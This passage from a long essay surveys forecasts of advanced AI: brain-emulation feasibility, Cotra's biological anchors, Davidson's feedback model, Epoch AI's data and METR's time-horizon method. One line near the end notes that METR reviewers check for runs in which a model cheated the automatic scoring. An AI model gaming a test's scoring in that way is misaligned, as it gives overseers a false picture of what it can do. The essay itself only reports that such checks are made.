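The "bottom-up" route that Bostrom proposed in 1997 resembles brain emulation, but it copies the way the brain learns and leaves out most of its biology. It requires powerful hardware, the brain's learning rules (he thought there might be only two or three), a suitable starting network, and cameras and microphones to supply experience. He argued that the starting network could be fairly simple because the cortex is adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.

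Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough for this within fifteen years, by 2012. They did not, and they still disagree about how the brain learns. Neural networks did start to beat other image-recognition programs by a wide margin in 2012, but their developers trained them with backpropagation, which Bostrom had described as biologically unrealistic. His route depended on someone discovering the brain's principles, and it is hard to predict when a discovery will happen. Emulation is supposed to work without such a discovery.

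### Scanning, interpretation and simulation

Scanning a brain in enough detail would destroy it, at least with early methods. Technicians would fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so Sandberg and Bostrom call for a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which would produce 1.4 × 10²¹ data points for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the images would take 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although software could extract the useful information from each batch and then delete the images.

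The second stage turns the images into a model. Software has to align the slices, trace every cell, find the synapses, identify each cell's type and estimate each synapse's strength. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, people traced cell membranes by hand at one or two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, one person would need more than 100 billion years to trace a human brain.

AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its errors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per reconstructed neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion and the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a young fish, so the cost with current methods would probably be higher.

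In the last stage, a computer repeatedly updates the state of every part of the model and exchanges signals with a body, which may also be simulated. The body matters because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual problems within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a realistic body and surroundings would take a few hundred trillion FLOP/s, a small addition to the cost of most of the brain models in their table:

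| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes | Date, ordinary computers | Date, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network | each neuron's firing and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and currents within each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
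| Metabolome | also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteome | also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2093 | 2048 |
| Protein complexes | also the states of joined proteins | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2100 | 2052 |
| Distribution of complexes | also where those proteins are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2119 | 2063 |
| Single molecules | the position and motion of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2201 | 2111 |

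Most workshop participants thought emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. Those two levels differ by a factor of ten million in the computing speed they require, far more than the thousandfold gap between the two classic estimates of the brain's processing power. Two participants thought a simpler model might do, and two thought emulation might have to include protein complexes, at least initially.

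Sandberg and Bostrom describe both sets of dates as the earliest years in which $1 million would buy the required speed, but the supercomputer dates don't fit that description. Those dates appear to start from Roadrunner, a machine that passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million. The same document's formula for supercomputer prices gives 2026, rather than 2019, as the year in which $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

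The supercomputer dates have been fairly accurate so far as forecasts for the world's fastest machine. Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, three years late. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than the supercomputer formula implies, but much faster than the trend for ordinary computers. At the end of 2025, $1 million of AI chips provided about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. That is an eleventh of what a spiking network would need, but about forty times what the trend for ordinary computers implied for that date.

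### What researchers have emulated so far

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is the easiest test of brain emulation. Researchers published its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, in 1986 after fifteen years of work. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 direct electrical links. A home computer can easily run a model of this size. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully.

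OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has reproduced basic crawling. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and feeds sensory information back to the neurons. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. But the modellers checked only five single-neuron models against electrical recordings, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The model's success is therefore weak evidence that the wiring alone determines what a worm does.

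Other researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without modeling the biology. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these networks predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving with more data at the same rate.

The fruit fly has given better results. Its brain contains about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have published complete, corrected connectomes of a female's brain and a male's whole central nervous system. Models built on the fly's wiring predict how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. One, published in 2024, treats every neuron as the same simple unit and takes only the connections and the probable type of each synapse from the connectome. Much cellular detail therefore seems unnecessary for some behaviours. But predicting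 responses in known circuits is still much easier than reproducing everything a fly does, including what it learns.

Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammalian brains. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain, completed in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people have checked only a small fraction of them. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully corrected the tracings of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

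Supercomputers have run much larger networks than anyone has mapped. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons joined by 10.4 trillion synapses, and each second of activity took 40 minutes to compute. More recent simulations, which use simplified neurons and run on clusters of graphics chips, approach the size of a human brain. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain, so the programmers had to make it up or generate it from statistics. The simulations therefore show how large a network computers can handle, but they don't emulate any actual person's brain.

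The Blue Brain project, which the Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched in 2005, aimed for more biological realism. Bostrom wrote that year that the project planned to build an accurate replica of a column of cortex, with 10,000 neurons and 10 to 100 million synapses, within two or three years, and later to simulate the whole brain. He calculated that simulating a whole brain in this detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200 times his own upper estimate of 10¹⁷. In 2015 the project published a model of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. It had more neurons than planned, but the team had generated the connections with statistical rules instead of tracing them in one animal. The project closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated the human brain.

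Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, also led the Human Brain Project in its early years. This European Union programme ran from 2013 to 2023, and he had hoped to simulate a human brain within about ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists objected to the programme's direction in an open letter in 2014, and after a reorganisation it focused more on shared data and software tools. It produced useful research but did not emulate a human brain. Both projects promised whole-brain simulations long before anyone had the data to build them.

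### Whether emulation needs inventions after all

The worm shows why a wiring diagram may not be enough to emulate a brain. In one experiment, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that could not be predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. None of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

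Measuring synapse strength is another problem. An electron microscope image shows a synapse's shape, which usually indicates whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. However, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that these look the same as active ones. They accept that if researchers cannot tell from images how the parts work, they will need to combine several methods or develop a new kind of scanning.

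Scientists could try to measure this activity in a living brain before scanning it. In mice they can record about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain, but physical limits make it very hard to record every neuron in a mammalian brain individually. They would therefore have to infer most of the missing information from the brain's structure. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this inference as an unsolved problem that requires new methods.

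Emulation does need new inventions in microscopy and neuroscience, but the weaker claim that it needs no theory of intelligence is still defensible. Its defenders can add that the missing inventions have clear goals. A laboratory can test a new way of reading synapse strength on cells where it has already measured that strength, but nobody has an equivalent test for a partly finished theory of intelligence. One promising technique, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. It can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

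Defenders also argue that a copy need not be perfect. Brains are noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation behave as the original might have with slightly different noise. Some experiments suggest that wiring carries much of the necessary information. One team mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the brainstem of a single young zebrafish and built a very simple model from them. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in twenty other fish. This is encouraging, but eye control is well studied, and the team also used earlier findings about the cells.

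An emulation built to achieve human-level AI would not need to preserve anyone's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a particular person from a "species generic" one, which would have normal human abilities and could learn. A species generic emulation would not need to reproduce synapse strengths as exactly. But it would have to learn as people do, so its builders would need an accurate model of how synapses change over months and years. Today's models mostly leave these changes out.

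Zanichelli and colleagues recommend filling these gaps by working on worms, flies and young zebrafish first. Researchers could record most of an animal's neural activity, map the same animal's brain and learn to predict the activity from the map. They could then apply this to mammals, whose activity they cannot record in full. Nobody knows how well it would transfer. Worms may be a poor guide because many of their neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing pulses common in mammals. Zebrafish neurons are more like ours.

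The lack of a worm emulation may also reflect limited effort as much as difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They blame earlier failures on immature tools and on the lack of an organisation able to combine many kinds of expertise. This is a reasonable defence of the idea, but it makes emulation harder to forecast. Progress would then depend on funding decisions and on experiments that nobody has yet done, and the growth of computing power is little help in predicting either.

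### Whether brain-inspired AI would come first

Even if emulation is possible, researchers might build another kind of AI first. While learning how to emulate a cortex, they might discover how to build something simpler that learns just as well. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves suggest that a model of the cortex's basic circuits and learning rules might work as a general learning system, and that understanding the brain at a higher level would probably make it possible to build AI directly. The field would then return to Bostrom's bottom-up route.

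So far, emulation's main competitors have been AI systems that borrow very little from neuroscience. Language models already write software and prove theorems, while emulation researchers are still trying to emulate a worm. AI has also made brain mapping far cheaper, but brain mapping has contributed little to recent AI. On present evidence, advanced AI is more likely to help people build an emulation than emulation is to help them build advanced AI. A successful ban on advanced AI would weaken this expectation by removing emulation's fastest competitor.

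### What a ban based on compute would miss

A legal cap on training compute would limit a quantity that does not measure progress towards brain emulation. The builders of an emulation would get the equivalent of a model's weights from a brain scan rather than from training. Processing the scan images would take some compute, but not necessarily as much as a large training run.

Counting the computation used to run the emulation would help only if the model had to be very detailed. A spiking network at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about three years to use 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's reporting rule, while an electrophysiological model at 10²² FLOP/s would reach it in under three hours.

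Limits on the number of chips could be more effective. About 1,000 H100 chips are nominally fast enough to run a spiking network, but storing the network's 8,000 terabytes of data in the chips' built-in memory would take 100,000 of them. Such a cluster would be hard to hide, but the operators could keep the data in ordinary computer memory and accept a slower emulation, so a rule that counted only AI chips might still not cover them.

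Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the two factors most likely to hold emulation back. If they were right, restrictions on chips would also slow emulation. Their view of computing power now looks weak for spiking networks, because the fastest supercomputers exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits for mammalian brains, and the shortage of biological data as a more fundamental limit. If emulation needs an electrophysiological model, though, computing speed remains a serious barrier, since the required 10²² FLOP/s is about 4,500 times LineShine's record of 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

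A ban could instead define the forbidden system by what it can do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on how the system is built, so it could include an emulation enhanced to think far better than people. An emulation running at normal human speed would fall outside the definition, and one that merely ran faster would be what he calls weakly superintelligent. Enforcement would also have to cover brain-scanning laboratories, whose microscopes and maps serve ordinary medical research.

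Regulators might get little warning before someone emulates a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if computing power is the last obstacle, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals as computers improve, and governments will have time to react. If the last obstacle is working out from a scan how a brain functions, computers will already be powerful enough when someone solves it, and a fairly small project could move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people.

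## Models that forecast from training compute

By Moravec's estimate, hardware as fast as a human brain was cheap by 2015, but the software was missing. By 2020 the most promising way to get it was to train a very large neural network, so forecasters began to estimate the total compute needed to train one instead of the speed of a brain.

They also had reason to think that compute was the main obstacle. As Epoch AI notes in a 2022 guide to this work, many of the neural-network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only with more computing power.

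### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast based on training compute. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had in mind a system that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%, either by taking over much of the work people do or by speeding up research. Such a system would be roughly human-level and need not be superintelligent.

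She estimated how much compute the training would need with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could afford that much. She treated the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough, but it is unclear what counts as the brain's training. It could be one person's upbringing or the whole of animal evolution. She considered six hypotheses and weighted each by her probability that it best describes the minimum requirement.

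| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, with training examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
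| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, with examples lasting weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | what all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution hypothesis predicts | | 10% |

(A network's parameters are mostly its weights. Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different figures, with 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones.)

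The lifetime estimate starts from a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's review. It performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because neural networks learn much less efficiently than people. For example, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played 10,000 lifetimes' worth of the computer game StarCraft. She then assigned very little probability to requirements so low that some company would already have met them, which raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The hypothesis still implied that a company could quite possibly have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion. Since none had, she gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%.

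At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that evolution has performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago. Most animals have always been tiny, so she assumed a constant population of 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems like a roundworm's, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. She thought researchers could probably use less compute than evolution did, partly because wild populations are far larger than a search for intelligence would require. On her assumptions, AlphaStar's training used less compute than a single second of evolution, yet the program was far more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that had the first neurons.

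The genome hypothesis relies on the fact that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a human. A network with so few parameters would need far fewer training examples. But a mouse's genome is about the same size, so by the same reasoning a few million dollars would have paid for a network that learns new video games as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build networks that learn new skills this way and had not come close, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

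### How long each training example lasts

The three horizon hypotheses carry 65% of the weight and share one formula:

**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP for each, ten times the brain's estimated rate, to allow for designs less efficient than the brain. Larger networks need more training examples, roughly 1,700 × parameters⁰·⁸ by her rule. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each example lasts nine subjective hours, or about 32,000 subjective seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × (6.5 × 10¹⁴), or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used a range of values for each input, and her median for medium horizons was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

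Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote a plain-language summary of the report. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he says that training of this kind would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the world's wealth.

Cotra calls the length of an example the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A mistake in predicting the next word of a text shows up at once, whereas a bad research plan may take months to fail. This measure is different from the time horizon used to test finished models. Cotra found anything from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

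Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training methods are much less efficient than that. In animals, this ability evolved over generations that lasted months or years, so developers might have to judge a network's learning over similar periods. Cotra estimated that even a modest version, a network able to master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, would need 3 × 10⁹ parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and training examples an hour long. By her formula, training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, which could explain why nobody had done it.

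Developers can also shorten the examples in several ways. They can reward each step of a long task without waiting for the outcome, much as adults praise children for doing homework that will benefit them years later. They can break complex reasoning into short steps and train a network on those. Skills learned on short examples may also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat human players in games of about 20 minutes, although its effective horizon in training was about two minutes.

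Real training would probably mix short and long examples, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the examples has the shortest length, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average example lasts 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some expected the important tasks to take much less computation to learn than she assumed.

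### From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by projecting three trends, which Epoch AI summarises. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

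Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5× a year after 2025. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP was 10¹² times as much. At 2.5× a year, growth by that factor takes 30 years.

The full calculation combined all the hypotheses and gave a median arrival date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more training compute than any of the six hypotheses estimated, which makes the later probabilities somewhat cautious.

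### Davidson's model of research feedback

The growth rates in Cotra's model do not depend on what AI can do. But AI below human level may earn money that pays for larger training runs, or help researchers design better chips and algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends her method to include this feedback.

His model simulates an economy in which people invest in chip research, software research and ever larger training runs. As the effective compute of the largest run grows, AI can do more kinds of work, including research, and progress speeds up. Two assumptions slow this progress: each further improvement takes more research effort than the last, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating others.

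Davidson's forecast depends heavily on the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second would need 10,000 times more effective compute, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. A simple calculation that leaves out AI's contribution to progress gives eight years between these two points. Treating the bottlenecks more carefully raises this to twelve years, and adding AI's contribution reduces it to five. When Davidson let the inputs vary at random within plausible ranges, the median was three years, with a tenth of the results under ten months and a tenth over eleven years. The median fell partly because the gap cannot be very large if human-level AI needs little compute.

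The model's main forecast is a median of 2043 for AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. Davidson gives 2053 as the corresponding date from Cotra's method, while Epoch AI gives 2052. Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts use the same estimates of the compute required. They differ by ten years because Davidson allowed more spending on the largest training run, added research feedback, and let developers reach full automation sooner by running very many copies of a model.

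Davidson acknowledged that his model does not treat data as a separate input and ignores delays in putting AI to use, both of which could make its dates too early. Kannegieter, who presented a review of the work to him, gave five arguments for later dates.

### Epoch AI's direct approach

Brains are a doubtful guide to how much training a neural network needs. By 2023 researchers had much better data on networks themselves, and had used them to find scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how accurately it predicts text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses scaling laws to bound the compute required, and combines this bound with projections of investment, price-performance and algorithmic progress.

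The better a language model predicts human writing, the more text a judge needs to tell its output from a person's. Researchers can therefore use scaling laws to estimate how much training compute would make the two indistinguishable over the length of, say, a scientific paper. A model that good could presumably write the paper, and methods that need less compute might also work, so the estimate serves as an upper bound. It depends on the scaling laws holding far beyond the range in which researchers have tested them. It also depends on how long the imitation is required to last, so uncertainty about task length remains. Epoch AI describes its forecasting model as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation might predict.

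### Checking the growth estimates

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the assumed rate for effective compute was 3.6× a year, while the rate in the data was 10.7×. The table separates the two sources of growth and shows how long growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take at each rate.

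| | Assumed | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical training compute, per year | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress, per year | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Growth in effective compute, per year | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Time to grow by a factor of 10¹² | 22 years | 12 years |

Counting from 2020, the assumed rate gives a date of 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. The 3.6× figure presumably describes the early years, when Cotra expected spending to rise fastest. She expected a slower rate after 2025, which helps explain why her median was later than 2042. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured on the logarithmic scale that determines the dates. Both forecasters predicted spending and chip prices well, but they ignored that developers were also training their models for longer.

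Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. It found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. She assumed slower progress because narrow benchmarks are easier to optimise for than transformative AI, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. If she had kept the 1.7× rate, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years instead of 22, so most of the error came from the choice of evidence. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

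The rate of 3× a year is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, ranging from about 3× to 4×, but Epoch AI's more recent best guess is 10×. With the same growth in physical compute, a rate of 10× would cover the twelve orders of magnitude in under eight years.

Crox also ran Davidson's model with new inputs and got a date of about 2030, whereas the online version originally gave 2040. The essay attributes the earlier date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but those alone moved it only to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on that basis he cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. Roughly half of the shift to 2030 therefore depends on a judgement about what AI could do in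 2024 rather than on the correction of a measured error.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distrusted the anchors and thought a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900, for example, but by 1920 building one was routine, and a steady trend in efficiency doesn't describe that change well. He also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones. He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

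Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* contends that most of this criticism targets assumptions about the development of transformative AI that the report explicitly does not make. Events have so far supported half of Yudkowsky's argument. Forecasters now generally expect earlier dates than Cotra did, and she moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. But this is because the existing approach improved faster than she assumed. No replacement for it had appeared when Astral Codex Ten reviewed the question in 2026. The nearest candidate, introduced in 2024, was giving models more computation while they answer, which Astral Codex Ten judged too small a change to count.

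The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the calculation mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, it will eventually be enough to meet almost any requirement, even rerunning evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that working out the date from them is still useful. But it concedes the more general point that the result depended on one or two rough inputs. Nostalgebraist had briefly mentioned that the estimate of algorithmic progress had a weak basis.

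The essay also argues that the choice between anchors hardly matters, because the high and low ones cancel out and the medium-horizon hypothesis alone gives nearly the same date. That is true of the average, but the individual hypotheses still give very different dates. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly 13 years of growth at 3.6× a year or 7 years at 10.7×. The essay acknowledges that the average may match the medium-horizon estimate by luck. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was Cotra's willingness to combine so many approaches (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*).

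Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it gave the compute requirement a broad probability distribution but used single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. With two more years of data than Cotra had, he also correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. Cotra had partly addressed the uncertainty by publishing conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess and letting readers change the inputs, but separate scenarios don't show how likely each one is. Her main forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

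*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of the compute required span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. At a growth rate of 3.6× a year, compute would take 36 years to increase by 20 orders of magnitude. The comment adds that she spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the growth rates, which turned out to contain the larger known error.

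Karnofsky accepts most of these criticisms but thinks the method is still useful for setting rough limits on when transformative AI will arrive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he concedes that the calculation treats compute as the only major obstacle, and that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training it describes. But he argues that by 2060 they should be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could think necessary, and will have had about 40 years to solve other problems. He put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060, and two-thirds by 2100. He would have found it hard to understand a 2060 estimate below 25% or above 75%.

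This is a sensible way to use the method, but it gives much stronger grounds for doubting late dates than early ones. Abundant compute makes very late dates less likely, provided that existing methods can reach human level at some scale. It is weak evidence against early dates, because there may be a method that needs less compute. Karnofsky himself allows that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring transformative AI much sooner. Faster growth in effective compute than he supposed strengthens the case against late dates, since developers will reach any given amount sooner.

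### What the record can test so far

Since transformative AI has not arrived, the comparison with Epoch AI's data tests only the growth rates. It cannot show whether human-level AI needs 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP. A forecast that combines a low requirement with slow growth can give the same date as one that combines a high requirement with fast growth. The revised date of 2030 also does not independently confirm Davidson's model, because Crox chose the new inputs in hindsight. Many people in the field now expect a similar date, but this is weak support because they have seen the same trends.

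The evidence so far counts against the lowest estimate, the lifetime hypothesis. If algorithms improved 3× a year from 2020 to 2025, they became about 240 times as efficient, so the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 were equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the hypothesis's median, yet the world economy is not growing by 30% a year.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also rules out the shortest horizons, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is now managing tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learned from. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, so success at hour-long tasks suggests that skills learned from short examples carry over to longer tasks, which favours the short-horizon hypothesis.

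Compute is a better test of that hypothesis. If the largest training runs grow 10.7× a year, they would reach the hypothesis's median of 10³¹ FLOP, measured in 2020 terms, in about 2027. If algorithms have been improving 10× a year, Grok 4 passed that level in 2025.

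## What current trends in compute and ability support

Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Researchers now have better measurements of that growth. They also have several years of test results from finished models, so they can extrapolate ability directly, without first deciding whether human-level AI needs 10³¹ or 10³⁸ FLOP.

### Growth in compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows 5× per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The trend is less certain for the newest models. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7. The two companies have probably disclosed too little for outsiders to estimate these models' training compute well.

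The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips, so extrapolating from a short period can produce a badly wrong forecast.

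The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. The biggest sites now draw almost a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If it does, and no other site overtakes it, the computing power of the largest data centre will have grown about 2.2× a year from late 2026.

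### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress because they can't count it directly, as they can chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its size, training data and year. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

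Tests of text prediction miss much of what developers have improved lately, such as training models to reason through problems. The estimate of 60× a year, published in December 2025 by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead compares how much compute successive developers needed to reach the same benchmark scores. A developer who is catching up can use better data and train on a stronger model's answers. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from, so 60× probably overstates the rate of progress at the frontier.

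Algorithmic progress also depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of an efficiency gain that earlier work had put at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, added estimates from the literature, and could explain less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales, so a lab that never trained large models would have seen much slower progress.

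Over three years, an improvement of 3× a year reduces the compute required by a factor of 27, while 60× a year reduces it by a factor of 216,000. The lower estimates seem safer for predicting what the leading developers will achieve. The higher ones are more relevant to how soon smaller developers can copy those achievements, and this copying is the bigger problem for a legal cap on compute.

### How METR measures time horizons

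Tests of finished models avoid much of this difficulty because they measure the combined effect of chips, data and methods. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.

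The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the automatic scoring. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)**

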